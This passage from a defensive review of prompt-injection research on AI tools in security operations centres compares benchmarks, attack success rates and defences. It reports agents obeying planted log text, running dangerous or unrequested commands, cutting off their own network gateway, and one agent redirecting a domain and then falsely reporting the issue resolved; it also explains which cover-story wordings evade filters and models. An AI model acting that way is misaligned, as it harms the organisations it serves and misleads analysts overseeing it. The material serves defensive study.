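Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found much higher success rates. Their benchmark, LogInject, contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (20%) carry planted text. They tested three commercial models on four attacker goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%.

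Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text across several log entries. Each fragment would look harmless to a filter that checks one entry at a time, but a model that reads the entries together can still combine them. The attack worked 76.4% of the time. *Poisoning the Watchtower* could not have detected this weakness because it gave its model only one entry at a time, whereas a triage agent usually reads many together.

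The researchers then combined an input filter, stricter instructions and a check on the model's answer. They report that this reduced the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. A 90.4% reduction from the 83.4% average would leave 8.0%, so they probably calculated the reduction from a slightly higher starting rate.

How much an attacker can achieve with an 8.4% success rate depends on their goal. If attempts were independent, eight of them would give an even chance of at least one success. One success might be enough to extract a piece of information or send analysts after a false lead. It would rarely be enough to hide an intrusion that had triggered eight alerts, because analysts would probably still receive the other seven.

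### How the analyst words the request

Nakajima measured how often the text he planted in a scheduled task made his forensic agent report that it had found no threat. He tested each of four models 50 times on each of four versions of the analyst's request, 800 trials in total.

The most structured request set out the steps, listed signs of suspicious activity and required an answer in JSON, with fields for the reasons and the supporting evidence. The most casual request asked for a quick look and a sentence on whether anything seemed suspicious. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

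| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured request | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

With Qwen3, the attack's success depended on the analyst's prompt. Using the same tool on the same computer, an analyst who filled out a detailed request would have seen the attack fail every time, but one who asked for a brief review would have received a false all-clear every time. A test that uses a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform when analysts question it in their own words.

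Nakajima's results don't fully support his conclusion that structured output reduces the success rate to about zero across all models. The attack still worked on gpt-oss-120B in six of 50 trials, and even zero successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.8%. The structured request also told the agent what to look for, which may explain some of the reduction. Casual wording did not always raise the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the attack in every trial with the most casual request but failed in 34% of trials with the brief review.

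Nakajima used Qwen3 for his demonstrations and may have shaped the planted text to suit it, which could make that model's results look especially bad. The test also covers only attempts to hide a threat, not the false accusations he demonstrated separately.

### Two kinds of fixed format

Nakajima's structured request and the fixed output in *Poisoning the Watchtower* both limit what the model can write, but only the fixed output made one of the attacks more effective than it was under plain field marking. This may be because the attacks asked for different things. Nakajima's planted text told the agent to reply with a particular all-clear sentence, which doesn't fit a form that asks for reasons and evidence. The false administrator in *Poisoning the Watchtower* asked for a "benign" label, which the fixed output allowed.

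The formats also differ in how much evidence they can hold. Nakajima's form has fields for the reasons behind the verdict and for notable tasks, so the agent has to describe what it examined, which a label-only form doesn't require. A SOC might reasonably prefer forms that require evidence, but neither study compared the two kinds directly.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The three studies define success differently. Karanjai and colleagues include attacks in which planted text makes a model report a harmless program as malicious. The other two studies measured only attempts to hide or play down a real attack. The 83.4% from LogInject is therefore not the share of attacks that a triage tool would miss.

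The studies also gave the models different material. GPT-4o mini read artificial log entries that always contained the planted text. In a working SOC, the SIEM might cut that text short, or a search might never retrieve it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* acknowledges that real logs could make attacks either easier or harder. Nakajima's agent collected its own evidence from a real computer, which is closer to practice, but he tested only one kind of evidence in these trials.

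Results can differ as much between models as between attacks. Shah tested whether planted text could make debugging agents run commands and found rates from 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model. Replacing one model can therefore greatly change an average over three or four.

The rates can also become outdated quickly. *Poisoning the Watchtower* compared GPT-4o mini with a simulated analyst, a program whose error rates came from earlier published work. The simulation predicted that direct overrides would change 92% of labels if the tool had no defence, but the actual figure was 0%. Across all the labelling tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.22, where 1 is the maximum. The paper's own results could also become outdated, and it recommends rerunning the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. GPT-4o mini was already nearly two years old when the paper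 was published, and Nakajima's models all date from 2025.

### What developers' tests cover

Newer models do much better on general injection tests. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (its published account of the model's tests and risks) that the model resists injection better than its predecessor in coding, computer use and web browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models do so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much about them. OpenAI trained another model to find new attacks.

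Some current models are less resistant. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3% across 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the highest, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones, which matters to SOCs that run open models to keep attack data on their own machines.

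These figures appear to give the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks succeeds. If so, and if the attacks were independent, 94.3% would correspond to a success rate of about 17% per attack. The 94.3% figure isn't directly comparable with the 68% in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which comes from one attempt per log entry.

None of the developers' published injection tests appears to use security logs. VentureBeat compared the tests developers had published for their models in spring 2026. Anthropic tested tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, while OpenAI tested connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta used a general set of agent tasks, and Google published no injection test. Press accounts of Gray Swan's tracker don't mention security logs either.

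A model that resists manipulation in a browser may not resist it in alert triage. An attacker who hijacks a browser agent usually wants it to do something the user never requested, such as sending private data to a stranger, and a model can learn to recognise such a request as out of place. A wrong "benign" verdict is harder to recognise this way because giving verdicts is the triage agent's job. Training a model to ignore commands in its data also doesn't teach it to doubt false statements in that data.

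### A late-2026 model on security logs

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a November 2026 preprint by Canale, tests this directly. Canale gave Gemini 4 and a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, simulated alerts from an imaginary company of 200 people, with attacks mixed into legitimate activity that resembled them. The models received up to 25 events per alert, along with facts about the people and devices involved, and Canale told them to treat every field as untrusted data.

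Fixed instructions planted by the attacker, such as orders to classify the activity as benign, rarely worked. Canale compared each case with the same case without the planted text. Even when planted in every field the attacker could write to, the instructions caused flash-lite to close only one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. They also caused flash-lite to keep open three attacks it would otherwise have closed, so they may have harmed the attacker more than they helped.

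He then had flash-lite play the attacker. It wrote a piece of text, saw the triage model's verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. The counts after each attempt are calculated from the percentages he reports and exclude cases each model closed without planted text.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
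| Closed after one attempt | 6 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 of 27 | not tested |

The successful texts were cover stories that presented the activity as authorised maintenance or a routine check, sometimes with an invented ticket number. They contained no instructions to the model. This agrees with *Poisoning the Watchtower*, where direct overrides failed to change labels but false claims of authority succeeded. Warning the model to treat fields as data doesn't help when the fields contain false information.

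An outside attacker normally can't see the verdict, so the results after several attempts assume an unusually well-informed attacker. On the first attempt, which needs no such feedback, Gemini 4 closed four of 24 cases (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. Gemini 4 also doesn't always give the same verdict on the same evidence, so chance may account for some of the four. However, flash-lite is a fairly weak model, and a stronger attacker might write better cover stories.

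Canale also tested whether text written for one model works on another, as an attacker who practises on public models would need it to. He replayed the attacker's texts to a small Qwen model that he had trained for triage. The share of prompts that led it to close an attack rose from 28% without planted text to between 36% and 40% with it. In a version with further training, the share went from 15% to between 13% and 21%, so the texts may have had no effect on that version.

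Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test, 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for a version called Carbon. Canale's 17% is consistent with these results because the two tests measure different things. A SOC that chose a model for its score on general injection tests would still need to test it with false explanations in the kinds of logs it handles.

It would also need to run the same alerts without any planted text. In Canale's main triage test, which had no injections, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier detection stage had found, and flash-lite did so for 17. The attacker model's first cover stories led Gemini 4 to close only as many additional cases as it had already closed by mistake, and flash-lite to close about a third as many.

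## What changes when the tool can act

If a misled tool can also block addresses, isolate computers, change firewall rules or run commands, its mistake can change the company's systems before anyone reads its explanation.

A model's judgement can lead almost directly to action. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a design in which the model reads an alert, picks one of four responses (block an address, delete a file, stop a program or do nothing) and fills in the target. Its instructions tell it to block the address after repeated failed logins, delete the file if it detects malware, and do nothing if the activity is suspicious but unclear. In the web server example, blocking the stranger's address would be sensible, but if the model filled in another address, the firewall could block that one just as easily.

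### What an attacker can gain

An attacker may only want the tool to do nothing. An analyst can overrule the kind of bad advice that *Poisoning the Watchtower* measures, but a manipulated tool working unattended would leave the intruder connected.

Other attackers may want the tool to act against the wrong target. If the model that LevelBlue's consultant misled about a payroll computer had been able to isolate machines, it might have taken that computer offline, causing an outage that the attacker lacked the access to cause directly.

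An attacker can also use the tool's own privileges. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack that began when an analyst asked an agent to review a request that Cloudflare had blocked. The agent pointed the company's domain to an address the attacker controlled, then reported the issue as resolved. The attacker didn't need permission to change the domain settings because the agent already had it. Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. In its Datadog demonstration, the agent ran the attacker's code and gave away cloud credentials. Tenet ran these tests in its own lab, so the rate may not apply to agents with other settings or fewer permissions.

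### Acting before checking

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether models act on the right targets during a simulated intrusion. The attacker starts with a phishing email, uses a stolen login, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The defending agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, and can isolate computers, block domains or reset accounts. Every scenario contains planted text. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Barnes reports for 40 runs per model.

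| Model | Runs with any containment | Runs with a wrong containment | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against something harmless. In a company, that could mean isolating a healthy server along with the infected computer.

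Barnes considers Claude better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because Claude investigated for longer and made fewer mistakes. However, among the runs in which each model acted, 72% of Claude's included a wrong action, compared with between 70% and 83% for the other models. Claude therefore made fewer mistakes largely because it contained nothing in 15 runs, and in those runs the attack continued. Barnes's scoring doesn't penalise a failure to contain the attack, so it can't show which model would have limited the damage best.

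Obvious planted commands rarely worked. When the planted text was written to fit the incident, the models used a tool on something named in it in 15% to 25% of runs. Those runs could include harmless searches as well as wrong containments. Barnes ran no scenarios without planted text, so it is unclear how many of the wrong actions the models would have taken anyway.

### Commands planted in cloud logs

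Shah's LogJack benchmark tests debugging agents that read a cloud application's logs to find out why it failed and can then run commands to repair it. An outsider can often get text into those logs just by causing an error.

In April 2026, Shah gave eight models logs and error reports containing 32 different planted instructions, each in five trials. If an agent had obeyed one on a live system, it might have granted someone extra permissions, copied data out or run an attacker's program. The test software intercepted the models' commands, so none took effect.

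Shah ran the trials twice, first telling the agents that they could investigate and fix problems, then telling them to report their findings without fixing anything. He also gave the agents ten records with no planted instructions. The table gives the share of trials in which each model ran a command.

| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, fixes forbidden | Any dangerous command, fixes allowed | Dangerous command on harmless logs, fixes allowed |
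|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the agents not to fix anything nearly eliminated the attack for seven models, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. The agents could still run commands in these trials, so the protection depended entirely on the model following the instruction. An agent without any tool for changing systems could not have carried out these commands, even if the text had misled it.

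The figures for planted commands count only exact copies, so they can miss cases where the attacker would still have affected the system. In one case, Gemini recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the attacker's web address, but then ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Claude Sonnet never ran a planted command, but in 31 of 160 trials it ran commands of its own that the test software classified as dangerous. Some of these may have been reasonable, because the software classified commands by matching patterns, a method Shah calls brittle. Sonnet ran no such commands in 50 trials on harmless logs, so something in the attack logs probably prompted them. It had noticed the planted text in 115 of the 160 trials, and Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

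Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of tests on harmless logs, so an agent can be dangerous without an attacker. Some of those logs described incidents that staff had already resolved, including the commands they had used, to test whether an agent would repeat them. A team that measured only attacks would miss this fault. It would also overestimate the effect of planted text on Claude Opus, which ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on manipulated ones.

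Shah's rates come from eight models with broad access to commands, and several of those models were already old in April. Shah did not test agents that companies use, which may have narrower powers.

### Why the filters missed the planted text

Companies can buy filters that scan text for prompt injections before a model reads it. Shah ran several of them on the same logs. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 planted instructions, the most obvious one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI caught one but also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the results that tools return, so it couldn't catch any.

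The filters did detect the same instructions when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. He suggests that timestamps, service names and error details make an instruction look like part of normal operations. Real error reports often recommend a command, so a filter strict enough to catch every planted one might also block many genuine ones. A team that tests a filter with only the attack text could wrongly conclude that its logs are protected.

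Shah reported the problem to Google through its reward programme for security flaws. Google replied that bypasses of its safety guardrails were out of scope.

### Approvals that the attacker wrote

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested planted commands and false approvals on agents that manage computer networks. It gave three small open models 80 attack scenarios each, with the planted text in tickets, alerts, logs or chat messages. The models chose one action from a set of simulated tools, so no real network changed.

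With no protection, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 trials. The rate was 67.5% for blunt commands and 97.5% for plausible claims, such as a false approval or emergency. Telling the models that the text was untrusted reduced the overall rate to 25.6%, but only to 37.8% for plausible claims.

The researchers then had an ordinary program check the company's change records before allowing any change. The records had to show an approved change for that device, with the same settings and within the agreed maintenance period. None of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action. This result largely follows from the design, because the attackers could write a false approval in a ticket but could not alter the change records. An attacker who could alter those records would pass the check.

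Blocking every configuration change was less useful than having a program check the records. Blocking reduced unsafe actions to 5%, but in a separate test it also stopped all 30 approved changes, while the program allowed all 30.

### A SOC that cut off its own gateway

In a 2026 case study, Nguyen tested planted text on a working detection-and-response system that used a language model to read logs and whose decisions controlled a firewall. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only generate activity on a monitored computer. With no defences in place, the attacker got the system to take a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway, the device connecting the network to the outside.

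Nguyen then added a rule that every argument of a privileged action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted parsed field. Arguments can't come from the model's free-text reasoning, because an attacker's text may have influenced it. With the full defence in place, none of the eight scenarios ended in a harmful action.

The hypothetical chain below, based on the web server example, shows how a tool could end up blocking its gateway. It is not a record of Nguyen's test.

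| Step | What happens | Check that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The stranger's request fails, and the log records text in it that blames the gateway | None, because the log correctly records what the stranger sent |
| 2 | The agent believes the text and identifies the gateway as the attacker | Compare the claim with the sender's address that the server recorded |
| 3 | The agent asks to block the gateway's address | Accept only an address from a trusted parsed field |
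| 4 | The firewall's control program receives a request in the correct format | Refuse to block any machine on a protected list |
| 5 | Every monitored computer applies the block and loses its connection | Ask a person first, or apply the block to one computer as a trial |

The field-origin check in step 3 works without deciding whether the stranger is lying. The program refuses the gateway's address because it appears only in text the stranger wrote. The tool can still block the stranger, because the sender's address comes from the network connection. Checking the request's format would not help, because the gateway's address is valid.

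This check can still let a bad action through. Many gateways replace the sender's address with their own when they pass traffic on, so a server's log may correctly record the gateway as the sender. The gateway's address would then come from a trusted field, and only the protected list or the trial in step 5 would prevent the outage. A parsed field may also contain a value the attacker chose, such as a user-agent string, so a team has to decide which fields to trust. If planted text causes the agent to do nothing, the program has no action to check.

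Eight scenarios are far too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed. If they were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%, and no successes with a rate of up to about 31%. But the scenarios were chosen to represent kinds of attack, so those ranges may not apply to the attacks a company would face. Nguyen tested one model in one deployment and presents the results with that caveat. The study is good evidence that planted text can lead to a harmful firewall rule on a real system, but only weak evidence of how well the defence would work elsewhere.

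### Self-inflicted outages

A tool can also disrupt its own company's operations without an attacker's help. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds someone smuggling data out through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Blocking the company's DNS server would stop the theft but also make the network unusable. Another agent might mistake a busy login server for one secretly mining cryptocurrency and shut it down, locking out the whole company.

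Addington's system, Agent-Lock, puts an ordinary program between the agent and the tools that carry out its decisions. The program blocks any disruptive action against the most critical machines, whatever the evidence. It treats a machine missing from the company's inventory as critical. For other serious actions, it requires evidence from a source with a good record.

Addington tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic incidents, running each one five times. Without Agent-Lock's checks, GPT-4 took a harmful or incorrect action in 14% of runs on unusual but harmless activity. The rate was 22% when the log contained planted instructions or falsely implicated an internal machine. Agent-Lock reduced both rates to zero, but it also blocked 6% of valid actions against real threats.

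When Addington removed the check on where the evidence came from, eight of ten planted instructions succeeded, compared with none when the check was in place. This supports Nguyen's approach, but it is hard to reconcile with another of Addington's results. A version that checked only the format of each action had an 18% violation rate on a set of 15 cases that included the same ten. Eight successes would be more than half of that set, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

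The tests covered only individual actions. Agent-Lock also has rules to stop a series of smaller actions from cutting the SOC off from its monitoring or login systems, but Addington has not yet tested those rules.

Protecting critical machines from the tool can also delay the response to an attack. If an intruder takes over a login server, the tool cannot isolate it, so a person has to be available to decide, even at a weekend, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Some organisations accept the delay because a wrong action could be worse. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) notes that guidance from the US standards agency NIST limits automated containment in industrial control systems to actions that operators have vetted.

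Another approach lets the tool take only actions that someone can undo. *AgentSOC* (2026) sends high-impact plans to analysts and starts the others in a trial mode, with a way to reverse them. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets its agent end a login session or isolate an email by itself, but requires a person to approve wiping data or destroying a credential. For each action, the agent must also prepare a script that reverses it.

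A reversible action can still do lasting damage. If the web shop's tool blocks the gateway for an hour, removing the block restores the connection but not the orders the shop lost. The block may also stop the command to remove it, if that command has to pass through the gateway. *SENTINEL-RL*'s design tries each action on a simulated copy of the network first, which could reveal these problems if the copy matches the real network.

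## Designs that limit the damage of a manipulated input

Filters and warnings in the prompt protect a tool only if the filter or the model recognises the attack. Separating data from instructions, restricting what the tool may do and checking its output with an ordinary program are designed to limit the harm when an attack misleads the model, so they don't depend on recognising it. Each of these defences stops only some attacks.

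| Defence | What the model reads | What it blocks | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Text the filter accepted | Familiar wording | New wording, false statements |
| Warning or marking in the prompt | Everything, with untrusted parts labelled | Many blunt commands | Plausible claims |
| Separation | Untrusted text goes only to a model without tools | Commands to use a tool | False facts in that model's answer |
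| Least privilege | Everything | Actions the tool has no permission for | Misuse of its permissions, wrong verdicts |
| Fixed check on the output | Everything | Outputs that break a rule | Wrong outputs that satisfy the rule |
| Queries before the model | Nothing, if a query settles the alert | Any injection in those alerts | Attacks that match the query |
| Human review | Everything | Errors the reviewer can see | Errors that the model's summary hides |

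### Recognising the attack

A filter scans text before the model reads it and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injection. In the web server example, it would probably catch a user agent that ordered the model to ignore its instructions, but would probably accept one claiming that the company had approved the scan, because real tickets and logs contain such sentences. In the NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C advises developers to be wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

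Warnings leave the text in place and tell the model which parts to distrust. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, as field marking does for logs. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in the data it is given to process.

These defences often fail against attacks designed specifically for them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person writes a text and revises it based on the defended model's response. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original tests of most had found success rates near zero.

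*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker less help. The attacker was a language model that wasn't told which defence it faced, was given only each text's success rate, and had six rounds to improve the text. The table combines results from the two studies. The *AutoDojo* figures are for agents running on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
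|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard and got past it 71% of the time, but their attacker could see the filter's confidence score after every attempt. An outsider attacking a SOC normally sees neither the score nor the verdict, so both studies probably overstate what such an attacker could do on the first try. But PIGuard and several other filters are public, so an attacker can practise on a copy. Human attackers also did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while participants in a public competition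 together succeeded in all of them.

Filters can also remove text that the agent needs. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. In a SOC, the removed text could be evidence of an attack.

The tasks in these tests were mostly office work, such as banking and messaging, and none involved triage, but one result is still worrying for triage. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the action depended on what the agent found in the data. An analyst who asks an agent to investigate an alert and respond is making the second kind of request.

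Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and they stop some unsophisticated attacks. A SOC can reasonably use one, as long as it doesn't assume the filter will block attacks in practice at the same rate as it blocks known attacks.

### Retries

Even an accurate success rate can make a defence look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

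1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Karanjai and colleagues' combined defence left attackers with an 8.4% success rate. At that rate, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.916¹⁰, or about 58%. For fifty attempts, it would be about 99%.

Retrying an attack is also getting cheaper. In November 2026, the NCSC published advice on automated attack frameworks, which use multiple AI agents to look for weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, attackers run these frameworks at low cost, and one security company has tracked 10,848 services running them.

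The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Published tests of Anthropic's models allow a rough check. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The predictions use the success rate for one attempt.

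| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 9.4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, an average of 4.7%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in the vulnerable half and failed in the rest. The overall rate would be about 50%, instead of the 99% expected if every scenario had a 4.7% rate per attempt. A SOC with a vulnerable set-up would therefore face a much higher risk than the overall rate suggests.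 The setting matters a great deal, as all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and has a better chance the next time. But failed attempts leave records. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. The NCSC's November advice includes tripwires, such as fake credentials placed where no legitimate user would go, which give early warning and use up the attacker's attempts.

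A buyer should ask for attack success rates after repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic published these rates. OpenAI gave a single score.

### Limits that hold after the model is misled

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between two developers. A company wouldn't let a stranger change its firewall, so a model reading the stranger's requests shouldn't be able to change it either.

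Applied strictly, the rule would stop a triage model from closing many alerts. The company wouldn't let the stranger close alerts about their own activity, so a model that has read the stranger's log lines shouldn't close them either. It could still move an alert up the queue or add evidence to it, so an attacker who misled it could waste analysts' time but couldn't make the alert disappear. However, many teams buy these tools because they close alerts. A SOC that wants this benefit has to accept some risk and limit it in other ways.

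Splitting an agent's work between two models can protect the tools it uses. In one design, a planning model sees the analyst's question but never the untrusted text. It decides to fetch the requests from the suspicious address and pass them to a reading model, which has no tools. An ordinary program then passes on the reading model's answer without showing it to the planning model. CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, also tags each value with its source. Before any tool runs, a program checks whether values from that source may be used for that purpose.

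With this design, the stranger's text can't make the firewall block the gateway, but it can still cause the model that reads it to report that the scan was authorised. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks on actions don't prevent misleading text, such as a false summary, and that CaMeL's designers explicitly left that problem out of scope. The main danger for a read-only triage agent is a false verdict, so a vendor's claim that such a design stops prompt injection may be true of the agent's actions but not of its verdicts.

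These designs have protected agents' actions better than filters have. DRIFT restricts an agent to a plan based on the user's request, but also uses a model to look for conflicting instructions. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini. Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions, let through 7.7% of the adaptive attacks. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small Qwen model, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to bypass it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

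Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. They acknowledge that they tried only one kind of adaptive attack and that it may have been weak. Far fewer people have tried to break these systems than to break filters, so some of the difference may disappear with more testing.

These defences can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With Progent, the Qwen agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

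A fixed check on the output can be much simpler. With both the field-origin check and the list of protected machines, an ordinary program blocks a bad action regardless of the model's assessment. A team can apply similar checks to the decision to close an alert.

### Settling routine alerts without a model

An attacker can't inject instructions into a model that never reads the alert. Elastic's own SOC, which handles tens of thousands of alerts a month, closes some alerts without a model reading them (Elastic Security Labs, 2026). For alerts from services such as Okta, which manages staff logins, an ordinary program runs up to 16 queries to check whether the activity came from a known company address. If any query finds a match, the program closes the alert. Elastic's principle is to use a query for any check that a query can settle, because queries give consistent results, use no tokens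 and can't be manipulated by injected text.

Queries that close alerts can still be wrong. Elastic's published example looks for a low-risk Okta login from the same address in the past 24 hours, but doesn't require the login to belong to the user named in the alert. If an intruder took over a laptop in an office where everyone shares one internet address, a colleague's ordinary login could close the intruder's alert. This risk is inferred from the published query, and Elastic may have other safeguards. Requiring the same user and device would make the check safer but leave more alerts open. As with any alert exception, a team should test each query on recorded attacks before using it.

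Alerts that the queries leave open go to a language model, which must give a verdict, an assessment and a confidence rating in a fixed format. If the verdict is "False Positive" and the confidence is "high", the program closes the alert, usually within a minute of its arrival. If a false explanation in the input led the model to give this answer, the program would close the alert before any analyst saw it.

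### Closing an alert only on cited evidence

A stronger check would require the model to cite records that support a harmless explanation. AIDA has such a rule but relies on a model to judge the evidence. An ordinary program could do part of that checking.

To close the web server alert as an authorised scan, the agent might have to cite an inventory entry that assigns the sender's address to the company's scanner and a schedule that shows a scan at that hour. The program would confirm that both records exist, that they match the alert, and that outsiders can't write to the systems that hold them. A user-agent string claiming approval wouldn't count as evidence because the stranger wrote it. A search that found nothing wouldn't count either.

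This check can't show that the records justify the conclusion. If an intruder has taken over the scanner, both records will be correct even though the alert is real. The malicious TanStack packages likewise had valid proof of origin. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

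The rule would also leave more alerts open because, for example, an employee who logs in from a hotel may have a good reason that no company system records. Whether the extra work is acceptable depends on how complete the company's inventory, staff directory and change records are.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A person who reads only the model's summary can't correct what it leaves out, as in LevelBlue's failed-login test. A useful review screen would show the original records, mark the fields an outsider could have written, and list every search the agent ran, including those that failed or found nothing.

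Because of automation bias, a reviewer who sees the verdict "harmless" before the evidence may stop looking. Elastic's system could help because it separates findings from verdicts. Specialised agents investigate computers, cloud services and logins, and record their findings in the case file, but are instructed not to say whether the activity is malicious. Another agent then reads the file and writes the final report. An analyst could read the findings before the report, but would still need the original records, because a model wrote the findings too. The final agent can't search for more evidence, so it can't recover anything that earlier steps missed.

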